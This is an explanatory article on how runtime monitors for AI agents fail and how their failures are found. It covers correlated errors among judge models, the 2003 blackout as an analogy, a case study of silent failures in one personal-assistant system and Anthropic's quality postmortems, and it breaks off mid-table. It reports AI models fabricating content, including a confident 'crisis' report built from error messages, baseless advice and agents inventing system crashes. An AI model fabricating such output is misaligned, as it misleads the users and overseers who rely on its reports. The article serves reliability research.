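# Monitoring the monitor: how runtime monitors for AI agents fail, and how their failures are found

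## How a monitor watches an agent, and where it can fail

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. It runs a search or writes to a database, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task or gives up. An airline's rebooking assistant can be an agent, as can a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests. Because agents act through tools, their mistakes have effects outside the conversation, such as a payment sent to the wrong account or a customer told that a refund is coming when nobody has issued one. Companies that deploy agents therefore increasingly add a runtime monitor, a second system that reads an agent's activity during a run or soon after it and flags, stops or escalates runs that look wrong.

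A monitor usually works from a trace, the stored record of one run's messages, tool calls, tool results, timings and errors. The trace doesn't capture everything that shaped the agent's behaviour. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on runtime verification (checking a program against formal rules while it runs), points out that a monitor cannot observe a language model's full reasoning state. It has access only to the outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities.

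*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025 by the non-profit Partnership on AI, defines real-time failure detection as automated systems that follow an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and then either halt the run or escalate it to a person. This definition fits most of these systems. How much detection an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Sending money and deleting records, for example, are high-stakes and hard to reverse. Many monitors read the trace only after the run has ended, which is too late to stop a transfer but early enough to correct a booking.

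In practice, monitoring falls well short of the definition. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that regulators and safety experts assume a monitoring infrastructure that most enterprises don't have. (Srikumar leads Partnership on AI's safety programme and is also an author of its 2025 report.) Drawing on three workshops and a literature review, the US standards institute NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for guidance on monitoring deployed AI systems.

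Monitors are software, so they break too. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) lists four typical ways: monitoring stops without notice, it misses a gradual decline in the system it watches, it raises so many false alarms that people ignore the real ones, or it doesn't cover part of the system. In one of its examples, from building ventilation, an update silently stops the logging and faults go unseen.

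### Detection and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a monitor separates failing runs from healthy ones. The detection rate is the share of failing runs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs it flags. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that flags every run has a detection rate of 100%.

A monitor can have a high detection rate even if it can't tell failed runs from successful ones. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) collected 660 runs of an agent that served simulated airline and retail customers, of which 596 failed. They asked a language model, Mistral-24B, to judge whether each run had succeeded. It labeled 99% of the runs as failures, which gave it a high detection rate, but the probabilities it attached to its verdicts ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than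 chance.

The two rates pull against each other through a threshold, and the detector that Naagarajan and Streif built shows the mechanics. It never sees a labelled failure. It takes a set of trusted runs, ones that a deployment knows to have succeeded, and records the agent model's internal activations (the numbers inside the network) just before each step. Call these $h_t$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the trusted runs, in $d$ dimensions. Each step of a new run then gets a score for its distance from normal:

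$$z_t = \|(h_t - \mu)/\sigma\|_2/\sqrt{d}$$

A run's score is the score of its most unusual step, to which the detector can add other signals, such as whether a tool returned an error. The detector flags the run if the total exceeds the level that only a fraction $\alpha$ of the trusted runs exceed. So $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the operator accepts, which Naagarajan and Streif set at 10%. A lower $\alpha$ gives fewer false alarms but also fewer detections. The method assumes that future healthy runs will resemble the trusted ones. If the agent or its tasks change, the actual false-alarm rate can drift away from $\alpha$.

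### Five links

A good detector still isn't enough. For a failure to end in a correction, five things have to hold in a row:

1. The monitor covers the run at all.
2. The record of the run contains evidence of the failure.
3. The detector recognises that evidence.
4. The alert reaches someone.
5. That person acts.

A published detection rate usually describes only the detector. If each of the five links works for 90% of the failures that reach it, about 59% of failures (0.9⁵) lead to any action. An operator who has read "90% detection" in a test report may not expect that.

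All five links broke on one afternoon in August 2003, during a blackout across an area of 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs the events. Operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, relied on software alarms to learn of changes on their grid. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled without warning them. Automatic pages about failing computers went to IT staff, who did not tell the control room. A neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, but the operator dismissed the information. The regional coordinator, MISO, had its own program for estimating the state of the grid, which failed because it did not automatically receive the status of an out-of-service line. An analyst corrected the status by hand but forgot to re-enable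 the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, and later a second line's missing status stopped it again. The first major FirstEnergy line to fail, at 15:05, was not among the key locations MISO monitored. The alarm failure was only part of the explanation for the blackout, as the task force names four groups of causes, including overgrown trees.

The same links can fail when a monitor watches an AI agent, starting with coverage. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. Logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call quickly becomes impractical, and the data sits with several firms that don't share it. Network security teams faced this problem earlier and turned to sampling, for instance by logging one packet in 1,000. Sampling works for frequent events, but in a system with 100 failures a day,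 a sample of one run in 1,000 contains a failure only about once in ten days. Srikumar and Nguyen propose heavier monitoring where the stakes are high and lighter monitoring elsewhere, which is sensible if the stakes are ranked correctly.

The record is a harder problem, because an agent can fail without leaving an obvious sign in it. Naagarajan and Streif call a run a silent failure when the agent misses its goal but raises no exception, returns no error code and shows no unusual delay. Most of the failures they collected were omissions, in which the agent stopped early and politely handed the customer to a human. Some successful runs ended the same way. The state of the airline's or shop's database distinguished the failures from the successes, so a monitor that reads only the conversation may lack the information it needs to tell them apart. A later Partnership on AI report, *The Observability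 Gap in AI Agents*, found that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records that monitoring needs.

Even when evidence exists, a detector may use it poorly. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. The activation-based detector of Naagarajan and Streif reached 0.787 on their main test, but counting the steps in a run reached 0.716, so much of the detector's apparent skill reflects the tendency of failing runs to be longer. On a smaller pooled set that excluded runs with tool errors, the detector fell to 0.624 (confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). Naagarajan and Streif call this the honest headline for failures that show no surface signal, and it is not far above chance. A detector may also not be running at all, as in a personal-assistant system that had a dead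 watchdog and empty checks.

Someone then has to receive the alert and act on it. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) observes that the process typically stops at detection, so analysts spend as much effort on trivial anomalies as on critical ones. It proposes fixed rules that sort findings by severity. In its trial, the rules sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 to automated monitoring, which cut the analysts' load by a factor of 43. But no person looks at the findings rated as minor, so if the rules underrate a serious one, analysts won't see it.

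People also watch agents less than system designers tend to assume. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, found that they rarely monitored agents live. They glanced at a run or didn't watch it at all, and relied on reviewing the final output. The study suggests this may be because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so the habit may not carry over to longer jobs. Srikumar and Nguyen point to security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical signals, and 71% of staff report burnout.

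### What the number of alarms hides

A steady number of alarms is poor evidence that a monitor is working. A monitor that raised about 1,000 alarms a day last month and about 1,000 a day this month may still be failing. Some invented but plausible numbers show why.

Suppose an agent system handles 100,000 runs a day, of which 100 fail. Its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 90 of the failing runs and 999 of the 99,900 healthy ones, for a total of 1,089 alarms. Then the agent starts to fail in a new way that the monitor catches only 20% of the time. If there are still 100 failures a day and half are of the new kind, the monitor flags 45 of the 50 familiar failures and 10 of the 50 new ones.

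| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | 100 | 100 |
| True alarms | 90 | 55 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| Total alarms | 1,089 | 1,054 |
| Missed failures | 10 | 45 |

Missed failures have more than quadrupled, but the alarm count has dropped by only 35, or 3%, which is well within ordinary variation. If healthy runs set off the monitor independently of one another, the daily number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 31. A 3.5% rise in traffic would add 35 false alarms and cancel the drop. A team could average out the daily noise over several weeks, but traffic changes over that time too.

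Because failures are rare, nearly all alarms are false even when the monitor is fairly good. In the "before" column, about 92% are false. At the 10% false-alarm rate that Naagarajan and Streif used, the same day would bring 9,990 false alarms. They conclude that when failures are rare, a monitor of this kind should rank runs for human review, not replace that review. Even at a 1% rate, a team that spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 90 hours of reading a day. Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm people or miss critical failures, and the monitor in the table does both.

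If the team did read every alarm, it would see confirmed failures fall from 90 a day to 55. A better agent would produce the same pattern, so anyone who still believed in the 90% detection rate would divide 55 by 0.9 and conclude that the agent had improved and now fails about 61 times a day.

The missing evidence is in the runs that the monitor did not flag. After the change, 45 of these 98,946 runs are failures, or about one in 2,200. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen unflagged runs every day would come across a missed failure about once every three weeks. Planting known failures and counting how many the monitor catches takes far less work, but people can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of, and the loss in this example comes from a new kind.

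### Who checks the check?

One response is to add a second monitor that checks the first, but the second can also fail, which seems to call for a third. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes this regress for monitors that are themselves agents, which inherit the reliability limits of the agents they supervise. Monitors with fixed rules offer formal guarantees but cover few unforeseen failures. According to the paper, a key challenge is to design systems in which monitors fail independently of agents.

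The independence of layered monitors matters more than their number. For example, if two monitors each miss 10% of failures, their misses are unrelated, and an alarm from either one is enough, then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of failures get through.

Suppose each monitor misses 10% of failures, and half of those misses come from one shared cause, such as a fact missing from the trace. Both monitors then miss the same 5% of all failures. Each also misses about 5.3% of the remaining failures, and by chance these misses overlap in about 0.3% of all failures. Together the two monitors let through a little over 5%, about five times the 1% that an independent pair would. Three independent monitors would let through 0.1%, but three with the same blind spot let through about 5.0%, and adding more like them cannot bring the figure below 5%.

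The gain also depends on letting either monitor raise an alarm on its own. Many systems instead chain their monitors to save money. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its output classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share it flags. Both arrangements are called "layers", but in a chain the second monitor is not a safety net, because it never sees the failures that the first one misses. Two independent monitors that each detect 90% of failures catch only 81% when chained, fewer than either would alone. However, if each has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chain's rate is only 0.01%, which may be very valuable given the table above.

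How independent are real monitors? Many of them are judge models, language models that decide whether another model's work was acceptable. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often such judges err on the same items. Their test items were pairs of answers, one better than the other, and not agent runs, so the exact figures may not transfer. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had an average error correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

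$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

With $n = 10$ it gives about 3.5. They caution that this measures lost information and does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten. Stronger models were less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict, compared with a factor of five in the shared-cause example above. With a correlation of 0.56, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

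Earlier work also linked capability to shared errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlation among individually accurate models. The studies disagree on whether choosing a second judge from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models from one developer, or on one base architecture, share more errors. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference among frontier judges, with a correlation of 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The first study used multiple-choice questions and the second used preference pairs, and they measured correlation differently, so both results may be right. The cautious reading for a monitor's designer is that a different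 developer is weak evidence of independence. Hossain and colleagues saw a larger benefit from mixing strong and weak models. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.88 to 3.83, although three frontier judges alone still gave slightly more accurate majority votes.

A second check that works differently from the first should share fewer causes of failure with it. For example, an agent that joins two data tables wrongly can pair every row of one with every row of the other. The result is a valid table with plausible column names, and *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) argues that no model reviewing its own output would flag it. A rule that counts rows catches the error immediately. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), an early version of the monitor asked a language model whether the agent's final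 answer was fabricated, and blocked the answer if the model judged that it was. Of 118 such vetoes, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones, because the model had no means of verifying what it was judging. The monitor now relies mostly on code-based checks for that decision. Rules miss failures that nobody wrote a rule for, but a language model is likely to miss different ones, so it helps to layer the two.

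FirstEnergy's control room also had layers. When the main computer failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. IT staff then restarted the main computer, and the start-up diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarms remained frozen. The staff had checked that the program was running but not that an alarm would appear on an operator's screen, and they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force lists the lack of procedures for testing monitoring tools after repairs among the causes of the blackout.

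The neighbouring utility provided an independent check that afternoon because it had its own working instruments at its end of the line. At 14:32, 18 minutes after the last valid alarm, it called FirstEnergy's operator and correctly told him about the trip. He compared this report with his own tools, which showed nothing wrong, and believed the tools over the call.

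## Eight weeks of silent failures in one personal-assistant system

Few public accounts of how an AI agent's monitoring broke are as detailed as the reports on the 2003 blackout. One exception is a June 2026 study by Wei Wu, an independent researcher, of a personal-assistant system that Wu designed and operates. About 40 scheduled jobs collect research papers and news, file them in a store of notes and send digests to the user's phone. By June, the system had 4,286 unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code) and 827 governance checks, which each compare the running system with a rule about how it should behave, such as never offering the model more than 12 tools.

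Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents that got past these defences and stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. Wu counts a failure as silent if its error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. This definition is broader than Naagarajan and Streif's because it includes alarms that arrive without usable information.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped Wu build the system and draft the study, and co-wrote the incident reports. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, an October follow-up on the same system, Wu (2026) acknowledged the hazard of having the same pair build the monitors, judge them and report on them. Neither paper has been peer reviewed. The code and incident reports are public, so outsiders can check the counts and dates, but the judgements are harder to check.

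### Five kinds of mechanism

Wu sorted the incidents by what caused them.

| Class | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Quirks of the environment or platform | A quirk of the production machine killed a watchdog script |
| B | Mismatched design assumptions | A model left out one line of its output, and the program reading it by position put a separator in the "title" field |
| C | Errors swallowed or diluted | A used-up quota reached the user as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
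| D | Chained hallucination and fabrication | Error messages became a report about a crisis that never happened |
| E | Omitted operational steps and blind diagnostic tools | Nobody added a new job to the schedule |

In the class C example, a backup model provider refused a request because daytime jobs had used up the free quota, and it gave that reason in its reply. One program wrapped the reply in a generic 502 error, a second never read the body of that error, and a third kept only the code and its standard label. The evening digest failed for two days, and the alert contained nothing to help anyone fix it.

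Class E was the largest, with eight incidents, and its failures went unnoticed the longest. Wu found that how long a failure went unnoticed depended on the kind of mechanism, not on how complicated the code was. Ordinary bugs were found quickly because a test or the next run exposed them. The failures that went unnoticed for a long time were in the schedule, the operating system's permissions and the monitoring of the monitors, where no test ran.

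Wu and Claude assigned the classes without independent annotators, so there is no measure of how often other people would agree. Wu concedes that reasonable observers might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents were "silent". The proportions also come from one system on one computer. Class D failures require a model that writes reports from collected material, which many agents don't do.

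The same mechanisms also occur in other systems. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, describes a timer that was supposed to switch shows to live at the right moment. The timer ran every 60 seconds, but the production software lacked time-zone files, so it failed to read any time zone and skipped every show. It logged no errors, and only a user at a venue could notice the failure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks. This supports Wu's claim that such failures are widespread, but it doesn't support the five classes, because the data come from security tasks and the paper classifies failures differently.

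### How an error message became a "platform crisis"

Class D builds on an older idea from cloud computing. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and defined gray failure as a state in which at least one application using a system observes that it is unhealthy, while the system's own failure detector observes that it is healthy. In one case, virtual machines lost their network connections, but the detector kept receiving their heartbeats (regular signals that a component is alive) over a local route that still worked, so nothing triggered a repair until a user complained.

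In gray failure the user at least knows that something is wrong. Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for a failure in which the system turns an error into fluent, believable output, so that the user has no reason to complain either. The clearest case went through six steps:

1. A nightly job went through about 290 notes. A model extracted "signals" from them, and a final call to a model combined the signals into an analysis.
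2. Text from a web page contained a malformed character. The program that was writing a request to the model crashed partway and sent an incomplete request.
3. The program that passes requests to the model rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function wrote this message to standard output, the same channel through which the extraction step returned its results. The calling script therefore saved the error message as if it were a signal.
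5. The final model call received error messages where it expected news, along with an instruction to find connections. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

After the crash in step 2, each component worked as designed. Wu's most important repair, only a few characters long, sent diagnostic messages to a separate error channel so that they could no longer mix with results.

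Wu divides such incidents into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the damage, and a concealer that hides it. Here the malformed character was the trigger and the shared output channel was the amplifier. A status file that records "ok" regardless of what happened is a typical concealer. Removing the bad character would have fixed only that night's run, because another malformed input would eventually arrive. Wu reports that every recurrence in the study followed a repair that fixed only the trigger.

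Three more incidents belong to class D. In one, the system stored an alert in the chat history as an ordinary assistant message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told the user to give a scheduling program full access to the disk. Nothing in the conversation supported this advice, so it was a fabrication, even though missing disk access turned out weeks later to cause a different fault. In another incident, the model received a list of papers relevant to the user's project and announced that the project had shipped a release.

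In the last case, a weekly review failed, and a simple backup script sent leftover headings in its place and recorded that a model had written them. No model fabricated anything, but the result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

Agents can also invent failures without any bug in the surrounding software. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites a study by Rodriguez and colleagues in which deployed agents facing impossible constraints made up external problems and even system crashes. Giving them accurate information during the session did not correct the behaviour. Repairs like Wu's, which keep error text out of a model's input, would not prevent such fabrications.

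### Monitors that stopped, ran empty or could not look

Coverage was often the first to break of the five links between a failure and its correction. *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026), a post from May, describes a new analysis job that never ran. The system's list of jobs showed it as enabled, but nobody had added it to the computer's schedule. The user noticed after 48 hours, when two evening reports had failed to arrive.

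Three small faults had hidden the omission. An inspection script searched for only one of two possible warnings about mismatches between the list and the schedule. The tool that edits the schedule could report success for a change that the computer had rejected. And a job that never starts writes no log, so a log monitor had no error to find.

In April, Wu had compared the list of scheduled jobs with the governance checks and found that the checks covered only 5 of the 31 jobs. The same scan found 51 places where a script sent a notification and discarded any error. Wu ran the scan after three jobs, including the watchdog meant to report trouble with the others, had spent three days trying to send WhatsApp messages to a placeholder phone number. All 692 unit tests that existed at the time were passing.

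A watchdog also died outright and stayed dead for seven days, because nothing checked that it was running.

Some of the governance checks ran without checking anything. Each check is a short piece of code in a configuration file, which a central program reads from a named field and runs. In 67 checks, about 8% of the 827 the system had at the end of the study, the code was in a field with a different name. For months, the program found nothing in the field it expected, ran an empty string, encountered no error and recorded a pass. Because of a related bug, the summary counted results marked "fail" but ignored those marked "error", so it reported that every rule held when some checks had crashed.

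The longest silent failure was a backup to an external drive, which failed for 60 days with a permission error. Wu used the data to rule out six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership and a loose connection. The operating system's log finally showed that macOS had blocked the backup because, by default, it does not let scheduled programs read the whole disk.

The same restriction had blocked Wu's diagnostic tools. They returned empty output, which the diagnosis program recorded as normal. An empty list of file locks can mean that there are no locks or that the tool lacked permission to look, and the record did not distinguish the two. Wu's tools now save error messages separately and label denied requests as denied.

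The gateway, the program that carries messages between the system and its user, was down for nine hours, and its three alarms all failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A second script detected the outage but only wrote a warning to a log. A third restarted the gateway and reported success without checking that it was working. The alarms failed because of separate defects rather than a shared blind spot, and each defect would have made its alarm useless in any similar outage.

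Wu found more broken checks after the June study by going through the system's monitoring code in August and September and asking what each check would output if the thing it verified had already failed. The program that verified the audit log returned "ok" even if someone had deleted the entire log. A scan for leaked passwords printed "no leaks" even when it could not run. A weekly health test had passed for three months, but it was testing the last backup model instead of the main one. For four months, a monitor for software upgrades had existed only in the documentation.

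### Who noticed

A person found about 70% of the incidents, or roughly 15 of the 22, by reading the output as a user would and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Tests and pre-launch inspections found almost none.

That last figure is almost true by definition, because a fault that the tests caught in time never became a silent incident. The 70% is more informative, but Wu calls it a qualitative share and warns that it may reflect an unusually attentive operator. A user can read one digest a day closely, but nobody could do that for the 100,000 runs a day in the earlier example. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to use the product without writing any code, watching for noisy alerts, late messages, thin content and poor answers. Over the next two months, this routine kept finding more than the automated checks did.

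The study also leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by June. Wu acknowledges this, and the October paper contains an example. For about five months, two jobs passed the wrong options to the program that saved their notes. The program discarded the content, wrote a note containing only the name of an option, printed "recorded" and returned success. The weekly review and the nightly analysis then used the 327 notes produced this way. Wu discovered them on 28 September, so the fault must have begun around the end of April, during the period the June study covers. It lasted more than twice as long as the study's 60-day maximum.

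### What an audit can catch

Partway through the eight weeks, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents. For each one, Wu asked whether the automated audit in place beforehand could have caught it, why it had not, and whether the checks added afterwards would block the same class of failure.

The audit could not have fully prevented any of the 15 failures and would have given a partial warning of two. For 13 of them (87%), the checks Wu added afterwards would block failures of the same class. The audit missed 12 (80%) because they concerned a dimension that no check had ever covered. Wu concludes that audits guard against the return of known failures but do not predict new ones.

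The 0% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Wu audited only incidents that the checks had already missed, so a score near zero was likely no matter how many other failures the checks had prevented. Wu arrived at the 87% by judgement, counting a class of failures as blocked if the new checks cover at least half of it. The figure doesn't measure how many recurring failures the new checks caught.

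The 80% is the most useful of these numbers because it helps in deciding what to do next. Improving the existing checks would not have been enough to catch 12 of the 15 failures, because the team would first have had to think of something new to check.

A repair also needs to cover more than the place where the bug appeared. Wu fixed a missing import statement in one script, and two days later an automated editing tool made the same mistake in eight others. The most durable repairs turned a lesson into a general rule and then into a program that scans all the code for violations. Wu recorded no recurrence of any failure covered by such a program, but the record spans only a few weeks. Other teams have developed more systematic methods for turning incidents into rules.

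### Heartbeats and separate alert routes

Wu made two changes to address the dead watchdog. If the watchdog hits an error, it now sends an alarm before it stops. It also updates a small file on every run, and an independent job raises an alarm if the file gets too old, which means the watchdog is no longer running. This second alarm works even if the watchdog stops too suddenly to send its own.

A heartbeat shows only that the component sending it is running. Huang and colleagues give the example of a server whose request-handling module is stuck while its heartbeat module keeps running. The failure detector reports the server as healthy even though its clients get no answers. A heartbeat is therefore more useful if the last step of the real work sends it.

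The same idea can test the whole route from the monitor to a person. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, an alert for a widely used monitoring system, is designed to fire continuously. An outside service receives it and notifies someone if it stops. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* recommends this as a last resort for faults that internal monitoring can't report, such as a broken alert program or an organisation's lost internet connection. If FirstEnergy's screens had been set up to show a test alarm every few minutes, it would have stopped appearing when the alarm program stalled.

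The outside service has to run on a different computer from the monitors. In Wu's system, the monitors and the job that checks them run on the same computer. When that computer was off in August, both stopped, and Wu lost a day of monitoring data. Wu lists a check from a second computer as future work.

After the nine-hour outage, Wu adopted the rule that an alert must not travel through the component whose failure it reports. Alerts about gateway failures now go out through another channel. Much larger organisations have had the same problem. Airbnb's *Monitoring reliably at scale* describes how the company found it had built its metrics pipeline on the systems the pipeline was supposed to observe.

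Adding delivery channels also introduces new faults. In September, one of Wu's delivery channels went down for eight hours while the other worked. The delivery program reported total failure whenever one channel failed, so the system raised false critical alarms and sent duplicate messages, even though every message had arrived.

Wu also closed the gap that had hidden the unscheduled job by adding a program that compares the list of jobs with the computer's schedule at every audit. For the first week, the program only reported differences, and the list and the schedule both showed 36 jobs throughout. Wu then let it add missing entries, but a bug made a duplicate entry come back three times before Wu restricted audits to reporting again.

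### Breaking the system on purpose

A check may never fire because the system is healthy, or because the check is running an empty string. Wu tests which is true by introducing the violation that the check should catch, confirming that the check fires, and undoing the change. Wu found the 67 empty checks this way, after writing a new rule, deliberately breaking it, and seeing the check still pass.

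The same method exposed checks that searched the code for a forbidden phrase and found only their own copy of it. It also exposed tests built on the same wrong assumption as the code. In one incident, 12 tests passed because they used a heading format that the live system never produced.

Testing a monitor requires causing the fault in the monitored system, not just in the text that the check reads. One of Wu's critical alerts was supposed to fire when no language model was available. It searched a log for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. Its unit test passed because the test supplied the phrase. Cutting off the models in a trial run would have revealed the problem.

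Deliberate faults, like planted failures, cover only the problems people think of. In a larger exercise, Wu ran 16 destructive scenarios, of which 10 repeated known incidents and 6 probed suspected blind spots. The system eventually passed all 16, but only after the first attempt had shown Wu where to add checks, so the perfect score mostly reflected those repairs.

### A model that reads the output every day

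Most discoveries came from a person reading the digests, so Wu tried to automate the reading. Every morning, a language model that Wu calls the observer critiqued the previous day's output. According to the June study, it found real faults, including one fabrication and two bugs in the observer itself.

The October paper gives a more modest account of what appear to be the same two bugs. In the first, the observer looked in the wrong place for its list of jobs. It scanned three disabled jobs for five days and logged success each time. One of its critiques mentioned an out-of-date warning, which prompted Wu to trace the data and find the error. In the second, the observer received only the first 2,000 characters of a complete document and reported that it broke off mid-word. Wu checked the document, found it intact, and so discovered the bug.

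Wu then rebuilt the observer in two layers. The first applies five fixed rules drawn from past incidents, such as searching a digest for error codes. If a rule fires, the second layer, a language model, judges the document. The model must quote its evidence, and a program discards any quotation that does not appear word for word in the document.

Wu first examined how many incidents such an observer could possibly detect. Of 24 incidents, including two newer ones, 3 were fully detectable and 5 were partly detectable. The other 16 left no sign in the text that a user receives, so no reader of that text could have found them.

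In an offline test, the fixed rules caught all 6 known examples of fail-plausible output, raised no alarm on 4 healthy documents and missed all 4 examples of new kinds. When Wu disabled the rule responsible for each known example, the example went undetected, which shows that every rule contributed. Catching all the known examples is still weak evidence that the rules work, because Wu had written them from those incidents. The misses are also unsurprising, because Wu chose new examples that no rule addressed.

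The rebuilt observer's design makes that gap hard to close, because its second layer, a model, reviews only what the rules in the first layer flag. A new kind of fabrication that triggers no rule never reaches the model, even though the model might have recognised it. The benefit is that the observer makes no model calls on days without flags.

Before reading the data from the live trial, Wu set its rules and promised to publish even an uneventful result. The observer flagged nothing in 12 days of full operation. Without any flags, precision (the share of flags that are correct) was undefined, so Wu declined to report it. By 5 October, the observer's history contained 56 further entries, also without flags.

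Failures of the kind being looked for still occurred during this period. In August, Wu noticed that a nightly analysis had invented a credibility label and rated a social-media source too highly. Later that month, Wu saw that another analysis drew nearly all its citations from a single month. The observer had flagged neither problem. Wu wrote a new detector for the first the same day a person saw the flaw, and one for the second the same day a person saw its final repair.

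The observer itself had ten silent failures by the end of the trial, in four of the five classes. For about two months, its tests added invented failures to its production records roughly three times a day. When Wu was about to put its verdicts into effect, the switch for doing so turned out not to be connected. On the first day of full operation, its reports listed its findings as affecting the quality scores, but the program calculated the scores before adding the findings. A related detector twice reported that a working filter had failed, though between those two false alarms it found a real bug in that filter.

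The observer caught none of the ten during normal operation. Wu found them by reading its reports sceptically, auditing its code and testing the switch before relying on it. The first draft of the October paper listed only eight, and Wu found the other two by comparing the draft with the system's change log.

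## What AI companies' own checks caught and missed

Wu's assistant has one user, who also maintains it. Anthropic serves its Claude models to millions of people and ordinarily tests changes with benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. But in August 2025 and again in spring 2026, users noticed drops in quality that these checks had missed.

### Three overlapping faults in 2025

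Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the first drop to three faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude. The earliest began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spreads requests over its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished two weeks later.

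About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests affected was lower because each person sends many messages. Follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the wrong server too, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports contradicted each other.

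The second fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. The third fault began in the same week as the second, with new code for choosing each next token (a word or part of a word). In December 2024, engineers had worked around an error that sometimes dropped the most probable token. With the new code, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper bug. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on.

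Anthropic says its evaluations did not show what users were reporting because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes and because the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. As a hypothetical example of the noise problem, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and Claude answers 80% correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, but the score's standard error is about 1.3 points. The benchmark would need about 250,000 questions for that drop to equal two standard errors.

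At the 16% peak, the expected drop would be 3.2 points, which a test of 1,000 questions would often detect. But the test questions would have to pass through the same load balancer as customers' requests, because a separate test server doesn't have the routing fault.

Users' complaints were therefore the best evidence available, but they were hard to use. The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints then spiked on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but engineers did not immediately connect the two.

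Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from seeing the failing examples they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs, so the investigation depended on examples that users chose to send in.

Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and a test for unexpected characters before each deployment. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. The more sensitive evaluations reduce the noise problem, and continuous testing in production addresses the routing fault, which tests outside production could not have found.

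### The same gap in 2026

Complaints returned the following spring, and Nolan (2026) reported them in the Fortune article *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April. Nine days later, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products.

| Change | Start | End | What Anthropic's checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
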